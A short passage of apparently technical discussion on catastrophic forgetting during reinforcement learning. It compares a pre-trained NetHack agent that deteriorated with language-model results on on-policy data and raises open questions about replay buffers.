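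Pre-training does not always prevent forgetting, however. Wołczyk and colleagues' pre-trained NetHack agent still deteriorated during reinforcement learning. It played long games and rarely reached their later stages, whereas Chen and colleagues' models answered separate questions and were trained for only two passes through the data. Training a language model for much longer, on tasks it can barely do at first, would show whether it starts to forget as the NetHack agent did.

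It is also unclear whether replay would weaken the protection that on-policy data provide. Chen and colleagues succeeded with responses generated once per pass, which suggests that slightly old data may be safe, but they tested this only with supervised training. *RL's Razor* did not cover reinforcement learning from older policies' data. Tests of replay buffers for language models would need to measure both accuracy on the training task and abilities outside it.
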